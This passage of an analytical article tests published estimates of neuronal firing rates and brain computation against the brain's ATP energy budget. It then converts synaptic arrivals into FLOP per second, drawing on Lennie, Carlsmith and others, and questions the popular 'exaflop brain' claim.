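| ATP to pump back the ions from one spike | 2.2 × 10^9 | 3.4 × 10^8 |
| Glucose use, in micromoles per gram per minute | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Pump's share of the cortex's ATP | 50% | 112%, which is impossible |
| Share for resting potentials | 38% | Even 0% gives only 0.68 Hz |

None of these changes is plausible by itself. The energy per spike would have to be lower than in a rat, even though human neurons are larger. The glucose figure would have to be 50 percent above the highest value Lennie found and about equal to the 0.89 that Herculano-Houzel lists for the mouse brain.

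Several smaller errors could add up to the same result. With Herculano-Houzel's estimates of cortical neurons and glucose use, the average rate rises to about 0.48 Hz. The lower overlap between sodium and potassium currents then raises it to about 0.7 Hz. If the pump also uses 60 percent of the ATP, the top of the published range, the average reaches 1 Hz. There are already good reasons to accept the first two changes, and only the third relies on a favourable value, so an average of 1 Hz would not mean the method had failed.

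An average of 2 Hz is much harder to explain. Even with Herculano-Houzel's estimates and the lower overlap, the pump would need about 95 percent of the cortex's ATP, leaving almost nothing for the cells' other work.

The reported rates of 4 to 7 Hz would exceed the ceiling if they held across the whole cortex. With the same inputs, spikes at 4 Hz would use 1.6 times the cortex's total energy supply, and spikes at 7 Hz would use 2.8 times. If only a quarter of arriving spikes caused a release, 4 Hz would fit, using about 90 percent of the ATP, but 7 Hz still would not. Small samples of active cells are a more likely explanation for these high averages than an error this large in the energy figures.

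### Larger neurons on a fixed supply

Lennie attributes the low human firing rate to larger neurons using more energy per spike. Herculano-Houzel's comparison of six species provides a partial test. She multiplied published rates of glucose use per gram by the mass of each brain, then divided by the number of neurons she and her colleagues had counted.

The human brain in her sample is about 3,600 times as heavy as the mouse brain and has about 1,200 times as many neurons. It also uses about 1,260 times as much glucose, so glucose use per neuron is nearly the same in both. Across the sample, it ranges from 4.9 × 10^-9 micromoles per minute in the macaque to 7.1 × 10^-9 in the squirrel. The human figure is 5.4 × 10^-9, slightly below the rat's 6.1 × 10^-9.

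If human neurons fired as often as rat neurons, Lennie's scaling with the lower overlap would predict that a human cortical neuron uses about three times as much energy as a rat's. Under this scaling, a human spike uses about four times as much energy as a rat's, and maintaining the resting potential uses 2.6 times as much. The threefold estimate comes from applying these factors to Howarth and colleagues' budget for the rat's cortex, with housekeeping per neuron unchanged.

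Measured glucose use per neuron does not increase from rats to humans. For the cortex alone, Herculano-Houzel found that glucose use grows with the number of neurons raised to the power 0.944. The rat cortex has 31 million neurons and the human cortex has 16 billion, so by that scaling a human cortical neuron uses about 30 percent less glucose than a rat's. Either human neurons fire less often than rat neurons, or Lennie overestimated how much more energy they need.

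If Lennie's scaling is right, a human cortical neuron with the same energy supply as a rat neuron firing at 4 Hz can fire at about 0.6 Hz. With 30 percent less energy, the rate falls to about 0.1 Hz. Lennie's 0.16 Hz is within this range, but so are some of the recorded averages. The range is wide because spikes can use only the energy left over after maintaining resting potentials and housekeeping.

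Total glucose use can't show which explanation is correct, because a neuron that uses four times as much energy per spike as another but fires a quarter as often uses the same total energy for signalling. Herculano-Houzel found no correlation between energy use per neuron and neuronal density, which she used as a proxy for cell size. But she had data from only six species, so she could easily have missed a moderate effect.

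Recorded rates give some support to Lennie's explanation. They are typically a few spikes per second in rodents and around one or less in humans, which is roughly the difference he predicts. The comparison is rough, since the rodents were mostly healthy and the people were in hospital. Macaques would make a better test. In Herculano-Houzel's earlier work, the average size of neurons stayed constant as primate brains grew, so under Lennie's explanation macaque neurons should fire about as rarely as human ones. Even divided by ten, the macaque rates above are 1.4 to 1.8 Hz, which fits a human average near 1 Hz better than one of 0.16 Hz.

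### From the cortex to the whole brain

AI Impacts estimates that the average neuron in the human brain fires 0.1 to 2 times per second. The range combines the corrected animal recordings with an extension of Lennie's cortical rate to the whole brain. The extension assumes that energy use is proportional to volume times firing rate. If the cortex has 80 percent of the brain's volume but uses 44 percent of its energy, the average for the whole brain is

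0.16 × 0.80 / 0.44 ≈ 0.29 Hz

Starting from 1 Hz as a high estimate for the cortex gives 1.8 Hz.

The two percentages cover different tissue. The 80 percent comes from a cortical volume of about 1,007 cubic centimetres, which presumably includes the white matter underneath, while Lennie calculated the 44 percent from a volume of 475 cubic centimetres. With Lennie's volume, the cortex makes up 38 percent of the brain and the average firing rate falls to 0.14 Hz. The method also assumes that all of the energy goes to spikes, but in Lennie's budget most of it goes to other things.

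A bigger problem is that the result is an average over volume, so it gives little weight to the cerebellum, which is small but holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, nearly all of them granule cells. If granule cells fire at 3 Hz, as in Howarth and colleagues' rat budget, and cortical neurons average 0.16 Hz, the average over all neurons is about 2.4 Hz, above the top of AI Impacts' range.

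The energy supply doesn't rule this out. Herculano-Houzel's average energy use for a cerebellar neuron corresponds to about 2.6 × 10^8 ATP per second, twice what the rat budget allows for a granule cell's signalling, including its resting potential. That leaves half for upkeep.

Multiplying this 2.4 Hz average by the cortex's 3.3 × 10^14 synapses would give 8 × 10^14 arrivals per second, which is far too many: 15 times the estimate based on the cortex's own rate. Granule cells raise the average firing rate but have few synapses. Each receives input from only about four fibres, whereas a cortical neuron has thousands of synapses. Its axon reaches more synapses, mainly on Purkinje cells, but energy limits how many can release transmitter. Even if a granule cell firing at 3 Hz used its entire energy supply for releases, it could support only about 500 per spike, compared with 8,750 for a cortical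 neuron in Lennie's budget.

Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, fire continually at tens of spikes per second. They are far too few to change the average much, but using a cortical rate for them would understate their firing by a factor of a hundred or more. According to Levenstein and Okun, neurons in the sensory thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex, also fire faster on average than cortical neurons. A count of arrivals for the whole brain therefore has to multiply the number of synapses by the firing rate separately for each region, or preferably each cell type, and add the results.

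## Testing published estimates of brain computation against the power budget

Few published estimates count synaptic arrivals region by region. Most multiply one number of synapses by one average firing rate, which makes them easy to convert into watts:

power needed = synapses × average rate × energy per arrival

At Lennie's unrounded figure of 1.14 × 10^-14 joules per arrival, the brain's 10.7 watts of ATP can support about 9.4 × 10^14 arrivals per second.

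### Six estimates converted to watts

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each and a signal frequency of 100 Hz, which gives 5 × 10^16 signal arrivals per second. He then allowed 5 bits per signal and rounded the result to 10^17 operations per second. The bits don't change the number of arrivals, so the figure to test is 5 × 10^16.

The endnotes that Open Philanthropy published with Carlsmith's report contain many more estimates of this type. Ray Kurzweil's, from 1999, has 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at every connection, or 2 × 10^16 in total. Rahul Sarpeshkar's, from 2010, has 240 trillion synapses at 5 Hz. Max Tegmark's, from 2017, has 10^11 neurons, 10^4 connections each and one spike per second, though he offered it more as an example of the method than as his own estimate. (The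 endnotes print Tegmark's rate as "one (100)". The 100 is evidently 10^0 without its superscript, since only a rate of one gives his total of 10^15.)

Merkle's estimate of 10^15 synapses at 10 impulses per second can also be tested against the power budget. Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas (2012) made a much more detailed calculation in *Non-Destructive Whole-Brain Monitoring Using Nanorobots*, to find how much data hypothetical tiny robots would have to handle if one recorded the signals at every synapse. Adding up the brain's regions, they got 4.31 × 10^15 impulses arriving at synapses per second. Their later paper, *Human Connectome Mapping and Monitoring Using Neuronanorobots*, repeats this total and gives the brain 2.42 × 10^14 synapses, which implies an average of about 18 Hz per synapse.

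| Estimate | Synapses | Average rate | Arrivals per second | Power needed | Highest rate on 10.7 watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 5 × 10^14 | 100 Hz | 5 × 10^16 | 570 W | 1.9 Hz |
| Kurzweil | 10^14 | 200 Hz | 2 × 10^16 | 230 W | 9.4 Hz |
| Merkle's synapse count | 10^15 | 10 Hz | 10^16 | 110 W | 0.94 Hz |
| Martins and colleagues | 2.4 × 10^14 | 18 Hz | 4.3 × 10^15 | 49 W | 3.9 Hz |
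| Sarpeshkar | 2.4 × 10^14 | 5 Hz | 1.2 × 10^15 | 14 W | 3.9 Hz |
| Tegmark | 10^15 | 1 Hz | 10^15 | 11 W | 0.94 Hz |

All six estimates would require more than 10.7 watts, but the last two, Sarpeshkar's and Tegmark's, exceed it by less than the uncertainty in the energy per arrival. With the lowest reasonable value for that energy, 4.8 × 10^-15 joules, and the older textbook yield of ATP, the limit is 2.8 × 10^15 arrivals per second. Bostrom's figure is 18 times this limit, Kurzweil's 7 times and Merkle's 3.6 times. The estimate by Martins and colleagues is 1.5 times the limit, and even the bottom of their error range, 3.45 × 10^15, is above it. Sarpeshkar's and Tegmark's figures are below it.

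Dividing the brain's 1.3 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second by the three estimates that exceed the power budget most gives 2,600 ATP per spike arrival for Bostrom's, 6,400 for Kurzweil's and 13,000 for Merkle's. Carrying a spike through the neuron takes about 17,000 ATP per synapse, after correcting for overlapping currents, so on these estimates the brain would run short of energy even if no synapse released any transmitter. The estimate by Martins and colleagues allows 30,000 ATP per arrival, so it could fit the budget if only about 8 percent of arrivals caused a release and the brain spent nothing on upkeep.

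That way of reconciling the estimate with the power budget fails when the test covers the cortex alone. Martins and colleagues assign the cortex 3.03 × 10^15 arrivals per second, which would take 35 watts at Lennie's energy per arrival and 15 watts at the lowest reasonable value, but ATP supplies the cortex with only about 4.7 watts.

### Where the high firing rates came from

The synapse counts in the table all lie between 10^14 and 10^15, the range that most researchers accept. The estimates exceed the limit because of their firing rates, several of which are not averages of actual neuronal firing.

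Bostrom explains in a note that 100 Hz corresponds to a simulation time step of 10 milliseconds. Kurzweil's 200 per second matches a calculation in his 2005 book, where he assumes that a neuron needs five milliseconds to reset after a spike. This is the maximum firing rate for such a neuron, and Kurzweil's total assumes that every neuron constantly fires at that rate. Alan Dix's 2005 estimate uses 100 Hz and calls it the brain's "clock period". With 10^10 neurons and 10,000 synapses each, it comes to 10^16 arrivals per second, which would require 110 watts.

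The energy limit rules out the claim that the brain itself sends signals across every synapse 100 times a second. It still allows estimates that high for a computer simulation, which might well have to update every synapse at that rate whether or not a spike has arrived.

The energy limit is compatible with Bostrom's estimate of 10^17 operations, which he presented as an upper bound. He wrote that the true value might be much lower, and thought his inputs were more likely too high than too low. The limit lowers his bound by a factor of about 50. He used the bound to forecast that supercomputers would be able to simulate every neuron individually by about 2015 if their speed doubled every 12 months, or by 2024 if it doubled every 18. Dividing the requirement by 50 makes those dates about six and nine years earlier, or about 2009 and 2015.

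Merkle could have caught the problem, because the same article gives his energy bound of 2 × 10^15 operations per second. At his figure of 5 × 10^-15 joules per operation, 10^16 operations per second would take 50 watts, twice the 25 watts he gave for the whole brain. He described the energy bound as "only slightly smaller" than the estimate from the synapse count, though it is one-fifth as large, and he kept 10^16 as the top of his final range.

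Martins and colleagues took more care over firing rates than anyone else in the table. They sorted neurons into three electrical types (regular-spiking, bursting and fast-spiking), estimated the proportion of each type in each region, and gave each type its own rate. But their cortical total matches rates of 7.5, 30 and 50 Hz, the midpoints of the ranges they list for cells under "appropriate stimulation". Using the waking averages they also list, 9.4, 15.0 and 23.7 Hz, would lower the cortical total to about 2 × 10^15 arrivals per second. That would take 23 watts, still five times the cortex's supply, and even these averages are well above most rates recorded in people. An overestimate is the safer mistake for engineers planning how much data a monitoring system must carry, but it makes the total a poor estimate of actual brain activity.

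Other estimates in the same paper's survey are less consistent with the power budget. One, which the paper attributes to Seitz (2007), assumes the visual cortex has 5 × 10^13 synapses and a rate of 40 Hz. The resulting 2 × 10^15 arrivals per second would require 23 watts, so the visual cortex alone would need about twice as much ATP as the entire brain uses. Seitz's highest figure for the whole brain, 2 × 10^18 synaptic updates per second, would require 23 kilowatts.

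Sarpeshkar lowered his estimate over time. In 1997 he assumed 2.4 × 10^14 synapses in "each cortex", doubled that, and multiplied by 7.5 Hz to get 3.6 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second, which would take 41 watts. By 2010 he was using 2.4 × 10^14 as the total for the whole brain and had lowered the rate to 5 Hz. According to Carlsmith, Sarpeshkar cited Attwell and Laughlin for the new rate, so the estimate combines a human synapse count with a firing rate from work on rodents. He also used 22 billion neurons, which is close to counts for the cortex alone. If all of his synapses are in the cortex, they need 14 watts from a supply of 4.7, and 5.8 watts even at the lowest reasonable energy per arrival, so his estimate fits the power budget less well than the table suggests.

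### Estimates that pass for the wrong reasons

An estimate can meet the energy limit even if its inputs are wrong. In 1996, Robert Freitas, one of the three nanorobot researchers, published a much lower figure of 10^14 arrivals per second, which he got by multiplying 10^10 neurons by 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10 Hz. That rate needs only 1.1 watts. With the brain's actual 86 billion neurons, the same method gives 8.6 × 10^14 arrivals per second and 9.8 watts, which would use nearly all of the brain's ATP. Freitas's firing rate was too high and his neuron count was too low, so the two errors partly cancelled.

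The lowest estimate in the survey by Martins and colleagues is John von Neumann's, from 1958, at about 1.4 × 10^11 bits per second. It is far lower than the others because von Neumann counted signals at neurons instead of synapses. He assumed 10^10 nerve cells, each receiving about 14 distinct impressions per second. If each impression were one spike in a human cortical neuron, which uses 2.0 × 10^-10 joules including the energy used at its synapses, the brain would need 28 watts. That is 25 times the power implied by Freitas's estimate, even though von Neumann's estimate is lower by a factor of about 700.

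At the other extreme, some estimates count events inside cells. In 2002, Paul Thagard reached 10^23 calculations per second by treating every protein in the brain as a small processor. The energy of a synaptic arrival can't be used to test this figure. It implies nearly 800 calculations for every ATP molecule the brain makes, but that doesn't rule it out, because proteins can change shape without using ATP.

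### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith used the energy evidence to choose a firing rate before calculating anything. He started from AI Impacts' range of 0.1 to 2 Hz, gave the most weight to the metabolic estimates behind it, and narrowed it to 0.1 to 1 Hz. He chose 1 Hz as the upper limit partly because Lennie regarded 0.94 Hz as an overestimate and partly because he was working in powers of ten. Multiplying this range by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses gave him 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second.

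| Synapses | At 0.1 Hz | At 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10^13 arrivals per second, 0.1 W | 10^14 arrivals per second, 1.1 W |
| 10^15 | 10^14 arrivals per second, 1.1 W | 10^15 arrivals per second, 11.4 W |

The highest combination would use slightly more than the brain's entire ATP supply, leaving nothing for resting potentials or upkeep. Lowering the energy per arrival to 8.3 × 10^-15 joules, to allow for more efficient spikes, reduces the power needed to 8.3 watts, or 78 percent of the supply. That is possible only if signalling takes about as large a share as the magnetic resonance studies suggest. With Lennie's share of 13 percent, the brain could support 1.2 to 1.7 × 10^14 arrivals per second, depending on the energy per arrival. The energy evidence therefore favours the middle of Carlsmith's range over the top.

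The range also lets the number of synapses and the firing rate vary independently. In an endnote, Carlsmith credits Carl Shulman with suggesting that the energy budget might rule out some combinations, such as 10,000 synapses per neuron with a high average rate, but says he hadn't investigated this. The trade-off between synapses and firing rate supports Shulman's suggestion, since a cortex with 10^15 synapses could average at most about 0.57 Hz.

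Carlsmith thought an average of 10 Hz was possible, though it would mean that Lennie was wrong by a factor of ten to a hundred, and said it would raise the top of his estimates tenfold. With 10^15 synapses, a 10 Hz average would produce 10^16 arrivals per second and require 110 watts, the same as for Merkle's synapse count. With 10^14 synapses, it would produce 10^15 arrivals per second, which is no higher than the top of the existing range. So 10 Hz is hard to defend for the brain as a whole unless the number of synapses is near the bottom of the accepted range.

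The power budget can't rule out low estimates, because a brain can always send fewer signals than its energy allows. The lowest combination uses about 1 percent of the brain's ATP. Carlsmith wrote that an average firing rate below 0.1 Hz wouldn't surprise him much, given Lennie's results.

He chose his rates largely on energy grounds, so the power budget doesn't independently support his range, even though most of it fits. Recordings from human patients are better evidence. An average of 0.5 to 1.5 Hz across the cortex's 3.3 × 10^14 synapses gives 1.7 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^14 arrivals per second, which is in the upper half of his range.

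### Traversed edges per second

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates how much the brain communicates and arrives at a similar count. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, measures how quickly a computer can move information around. The benchmark times a computer as it searches outwards from one point in a large random network of points (nodes) joined by links (edges) until it has followed every link. Supercomputer designers introduced the test because moving data had become a bigger obstacle than arithmetic for many programs.

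If neurons are nodes and synapses are edges, each spike that arrives at a synapse traverses one edge. AI Impacts multiplies 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and gets 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). At Lennie's energy per arrival, this would take 0.2 to 7.3 watts, all within the brain's ATP budget. The top of this range is lower than Carlsmith's, even though AI Impacts allows twice the firing rate, because AI Impacts uses a narrower range for the number of synapses. Like Carlsmith's range, this one isn't independent of the power budget.

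The calculation assumes that the average firing rate over neurons equals the average over synapses. AI Impacts points out that this fails if fast-firing neurons have unusually many or few synapses. The cerebellum's many granule cells, which have few synapses each, are a likely example, so a rate from the cortex, where most synapses are thought to be, is safer.

In November 2014, the fastest computer on the benchmark was Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which reached 2.4 × 10^13 TEPS. This is above the low end of the estimated range for the brain and about one twenty-seventh of the high end. AI Impacts estimated that matching the brain would cost between $4,700 and $170,000 per hour at the prices of the time.

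Each node in the benchmark has about 32 links on average, while AI Impacts estimates that each neuron has 3,600 to 6,400, counting both incoming and outgoing synapses. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little, because search time depends mainly on the total number of links. A bigger assumption is that following a link does as much as a spike does. A spike's exact timing might carry extra information, though one of the page's authors expected this to change the result by less than a factor of two. The brain also can't run the benchmark, so the comparison covers only how many messages move per second.

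### Machines advertised as brain-scale

Neuromorphic computers imitate networks of spiking neurons in hardware, and their makers often rate them in synaptic operations per second. One operation usually means processing one spike at one synapse, so it is the closest machine equivalent of a spike arriving at a synapse in the brain.

In December 2023, the International Centre for Neuromorphic Systems (ICNS) in Sydney announced DeepSouth. Western Sydney University's *ICNS to build brain-scale supercomputer* describes it as the first supercomputer able to simulate networks at the scale of the human brain, and gives its speed as 228 trillion synaptic operations per second, "rivalling" the brain's estimated rate.

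That comparison is reasonable given the energy budget. DeepSouth's 2.28 × 10^14 synaptic operations per second is about four and a half times the best estimate for the cortex and a quarter of the ceiling for the whole brain. It would be enough to deliver roughly one spike per second to each of 240 trillion synapses, which would take a brain about 2.6 watts. But DeepSouth would reach only 5 percent of the rate that Martins and colleagues estimate for the brain, and about half a percent of Bostrom's estimate. Whether the machine counts as brain-scale depends almost entirely on the firing rate assumed for the brain.

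The rating also doesn't show how large a network the machine can hold because, like the figures for the brain, it is the number of synapses multiplied by the firing rate. A network with 2.3 trillion synapses, about a hundredth as many as the brain has, would produce the same 228 trillion operations per second if each synapse received 100 spikes per second.

Western Sydney University's announcement also says that the brain does the equivalent of 10^18 mathematical operations per second on 20 watts, which is harder to reconcile with the first figure. This rate is more than 4,000 times DeepSouth's rating. The operations can't be synaptic arrivals, because 10^18 arrivals per second would take 11 kilowatts. At the highest arrival rate the brain's energy budget allows, each arrival would have to be equivalent to more than 1,000 mathematical operations, so the claim depends on how many operations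 an arrival equals.

The 228 trillion is best read as a design figure, because the university's page includes no measured results and still lists DeepSouth as a machine that "aims to be operational" by April 2024. The design uses commercially available chips that engineers can rewire through software, which would make the machine easier to expand or copy.

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, uses Intel's Hala Point and has hosted another large neuromorphic system, based on the SpiNNaker 2 design, since early 2025. Sandia reports that the performance advantage of such hardware is most noticeable in networks with sparse activity. The energy budget implies that the brain's neurons average one spike per second or less, and activity that sparse should suit these machines. They are still some way from general use. A January 2025 review in *Nature* found important challenges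 at every level of the technology (Kudithipudi, 2025).

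## Converting synaptic events to FLOP per second

Turning an energy ceiling into FLOP/s takes one more multiplication:

FLOP/s = arrivals per second × FLOPs per arrival

The energy budget limits only how many spikes arrive at synapses per second. Converting that number to FLOP per second also requires an estimate of how much arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce the effect of one arrival, which depends on how much of a synapse's behaviour matters. Two synapses could use the same amount of ATP but take very different amounts of arithmetic to imitate. Most published figures are between 1 and 1,000 FLOP per arrival.

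### From one FLOP to 1,000

The simplest conversion counts each synaptic event as one FLOP. When a spike arrives, the receiving neuron's voltage rises or falls by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, which modellers call its weight. A program can imitate this by adding the weight to a stored voltage, and one addition is one FLOP. Carlsmith credits this model to Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy at the time and now runs Anthropic.

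Artificial neural networks use two operations per connection, because they multiply the weight by the sending unit's activity and then add the product to the receiving unit's input. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so it needs only the addition. The activity of an artificial unit is also more like a firing rate than a single spike, and a neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate. If it needs ten, two FLOPs correspond to ten synaptic events, or 0.2 FLOPs per event.

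In 2010, Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated a minimum of about 50 FLOPs per arriving spike: one for multiplying by the weight, 40 for the shape of the response and 10 for learning. The shape matters because a spike opens channels that close gradually, spreading its effect on the receiving neuron over about 20 milliseconds. The 40 could be two operations in each of 20 one-millisecond steps, but Carlsmith was not sure exactly what Sarpeshkar had in mind.

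Adam Marblestone, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, discusses the figure of 40 in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*. He agrees that a model needs some version of the response, because spikes that arrive close together have to add up properly, but he expects a program could simplify the calculation or leave it out.

If all of a neuron's synapses have the same response shape, the program can add each arriving weight to a single running total and let the total decay. It then calculates the decay once per neuron instead of once per spike. By Lennie's figures, an average cortical neuron receives about 56 spikes every 20 milliseconds. Dividing 40 operations among them gives less than one FLOP per spike.

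For learning, Carlsmith allows from less than one to 100 FLOP per spike arrival. Many of the models he considered fall between 1 and 10, including Hebbian learning, which strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides are active together. The speed of learning affects the count as much as its complexity does. A complicated rule that changes a weight over several minutes adds less arithmetic per spike than a simple one that has to record something at every arrival.

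Carlsmith's high figure for transmission is also 100 FLOPs per arrival, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves a margin for whatever else a synapse might do. Marblestone's best guess is 10 to 100. He suggests that a synapse might adjust its effect according to its recent spikes, the concentrations of ions around it and the presence of neuromodulators, chemicals that act on whole groups of neurons. He would find a figure in the thousands very strange, partly because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms and each is noisy.

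These estimates are less independent than they look. Marblestone advised Carlsmith on his project and read a draft of his report, and both used Sarpeshkar's figure as a guide to the high end. Much of the case for 50 to 100 FLOPs therefore depends on one calculation that neither could fully reconstruct.

In 2005, Ray Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per arrival to cover interactions in the dendrites, where signals from neighbouring synapses can combine to produce more or less than their sum. Marblestone's objection to thousands of FLOPs concerns the machinery inside a synapse, so it doesn't settle whether these interactions require that many. Kurzweil meant his figure as an upper bound for simulating a person's brain in enough detail to preserve their personality. He multiplied it by 10^16 arrivals per second to get 10^19 calculations per second. The energy budget lowers the arrival rate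 to about 10^15 per second, and the total to about 10^18 calculations per second, but it doesn't constrain the number of calculations per arrival.

| FLOPs per arrival | What they cover | Total at 10^14 arrivals per second | Total at 10^15 arrivals per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adding a weight to a voltage | 10^14 FLOP/s | 10^15 FLOP/s |
| 50 (Sarpeshkar) | Weight, shape of the response, learning | 5 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^16 |
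| 100 (Carlsmith's high figure) | Shape of the response and a margin | 10^16 | 10^17 |
| 1,000 (Kurzweil) | Interactions in dendrites | 10^17 | 10^18 |

The total varies a thousandfold with the assumed number of FLOPs per arrival, but only tenfold between 10^14 and 10^15 arrivals per second. Even Carlsmith's wider range, 10^13 to 10^15, spans only a factor of 100. Better measurements of firing rates or ATP use would therefore narrow the final range much less than a better understanding of what synapses and dendrites compute.

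The energy evidence still helps assess the top of the range. Carlsmith's upper estimate of 10^17 FLOP/s assumes 10^15 arrivals per second and 100 FLOPs per arrival. At Lennie's energy per arrival, that many arrivals would use slightly more than the brain's entire ATP supply. Lennie's best estimate for the cortex is 5 × 10^13 arrivals per second, which at 100 FLOPs each gives 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

### Precision, failed releases and noise

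FLOPs also differ in precision. A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers, and a half-precision FLOP uses 16-bit numbers. Each extra bit doubles the number of values a variable can take, so 7 bits can distinguish 128 values.

Synapses and neurons seem to need far fewer bits than a standard FLOP provides. In one estimate Carlsmith collected, Christof Koch gives 6 to 7 bits for quantities such as a neuron's voltage, because noise hides differences smaller than about one part in 100. Bartol and colleagues found at least 4.7 bits per synapse, or about 26 distinguishable strengths. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

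Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for emulating a human brain cites even lower estimates: 3 to 5 bits per synapse from geometrical arguments, slightly under 1 bit from models of associative memory, and 0.25 bits from a model of Purkinje cells. The lowest figures are averages of how much information a network can store per synapse, so they don't imply that a quarter of a bit is precise enough for the arithmetic. A running total can also need more bits than the individual weights, since adding 256 eight-bit weights can produce a 16-bit number.

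Treating bits as FLOPs can produce a very low estimate. In 1996, Robert Freitas started from 10^14 arrivals per second, counted each as one bit, and divided by the 64-bit word size of the largest supercomputers. He got about 10^12 FLOP/s, which counts each arrival as only 1/64 of a FLOP. This probably understates the work, because one ordinary 64-bit addition can't add 64 different weights to 64 different voltages.

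The number of FLOPs depends on the number of arrivals, including those that release no transmitter and so have no direct effect on the receiving neuron. In Lennie's budget, half of all arrivals fail, so at one FLOP per release, the cortex's 5 × 10^13 arrivals per second would need only 2.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. But a program that imitates the failures has to decide at every arrival whether a release happens, usually by drawing a random number, which takes at least as much work as the addition it might save. A program that ignores the failures can multiply each weight by the chance of release in advance, but it still has to add the result at every arrival.

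Many neural network models leave out this randomness. Carlsmith guesses that including it would take few extra FLOPs, because the number of vesicles released seems to follow a simple probability distribution. He also suspects the brain has unreliable synapses largely because reliable ones would need more release sites. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him it was still an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in computationally complex ways. If it does, an average weight would miss part of what the synapse computes.

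### Cannell and Byrnes on the lower figure

Jacob Cannell argues for counting one operation each time a spike reaches a synapse. He multiplies 10^14 synapses by about one spike per second to get 10^14 operations per second. He doesn't call these operations FLOPs because he thinks floating-point numbers are unnecessary. In his view, a typical synapse is so small, noisy and unreliable that it does the work of a low-precision operation.

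Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s to calculate how much power a computer would need to simulate a brain. At an efficiency of 5 × 10^9 FLOPs per joule, taken from a list of supercomputers, he got 200 kilowatts. Cannell replied that an A100, a graphics processor (GPU) that uses about 250 watts, can perform more than 10^15 low-precision operations per second at its peak. At that efficiency, 10^14 operations per second would take 25 watts.

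Their answers differ by a factor of 8,000, of which a factor of 10 comes from the number of operations and a factor of 800 from the hardware. Byrnes suspected that the GPU was so much more efficient because it specialises in tensor operations, which process large blocks of numbers together, and he accepted that the GPU was the better comparison.

Cannell also objected that Carlsmith's high figure of 100 FLOPs depended mostly on one outlying expert, with the rest added as padding. Byrnes thought it reasonable to defer to Carlsmith's central figure for now, but if he had to guess, he would choose less than one FLOP per arrival once programmers had adapted the algorithm to silicon. Both men's estimates were below Carlsmith's central figure, though Cannell was estimating the work a synapse does, while Byrnes was estimating the work a well-designed program would need.

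Cannell's objection is partly right, since the estimates of 50 to 100 FLOPs rely heavily on Sarpeshkar's calculation. But the objection doesn't address Marblestone's separate reasons for expecting more than one FLOP, such as the effects of recent spikes and neuromodulators.

His figure of 10^14 arrivals per second is a reasonable estimate but too low to be an upper bound. In an earlier discussion, he supported it with a figure of about 10^-13 joules per synaptic event, which would limit a 10-watt brain to 10^14 events per second. Lennie's figure for the energy per event is about a ninth as large, so 10 watts could support about 9 × 10^14 events per second.

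### The exaflop brain

The popular figure of 10^18 operations per second on 20 watts, which appears in Western Sydney University's DeepSouth announcement, is far above any of these central estimates. Advait Madhavan, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, made the same claim in 2023 in NIST's *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, calling the speed "the equivalent of an exaflop". He compared it with the Frontier supercomputer, which needs 20 megawatts to reach that speed. *The Human Brain Runs On 20 Watts Of Power* (Spalding, March 2026) repeated the comparison.

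Reaching 10^18 FLOP per second would require at least 1,000 FLOPs per arrival at the whole-brain ceiling, slightly above Kurzweil's upper bound. The cautious ceiling lowers the requirement to 500, but a more realistic rate of 10^14 arrivals per second raises it to 10,000.

A reader asked in the comments on the NIST page what "equivalent" meant and how anyone had measured it. Madhavan replied by citing an appendix of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, put its estimates in the range of 10^15 to 10^18, and called the calculations back of the envelope. The exaflop is therefore the top of a range of other people's estimates, not a measurement.

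The appendix lists a much wider range, from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second. Two of its entries reach about 10^18. One, by Malickas, reaches it only at the top of its range, assuming 10^11 neurons, 10^4 synapses per neuron and 1,000 spikes per second. The brain's energy budget rules out that many spike arrivals per second.

The other entry divides each of 10^11 neurons into 10^4 compartments and allows 1,200 FLOPs for each compartment, for a total of 1.2 × 10^18. The 1,200 comes from *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004), where it is the number of operations needed to simulate one millisecond of activity with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents that produce a spike. The appendix seems to treat this figure as operations per second. Running the simulation in real time would take about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

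Neither entry describes something a brain does on 20 watts. The exaflop claim divides the speed of a hypothetical machine or simulation by the power of a real brain, which greatly exaggerates the brain's advantage over Frontier. The brain would be a million times as efficient at 10^18 FLOP/s, but only 1,000 times at 10^15 and 100 times at 10^14. Even those ratios overstate the brain's advantage, because Frontier's exaflop is in 64-bit arithmetic and 8 bits may be enough to imitate a synapse.

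### Three meanings of "equivalent"

Even an agreed total could mean three different things: enough FLOP/s to match what the brain can do, the FLOP/s needed to simulate it, or the fewest FLOP/s that could do the same tasks. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge, which has no single answer unless we know what the bricks are for.

Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. A sufficient number may be higher than the minimum, and it doesn't measure how hard the software would be to write.

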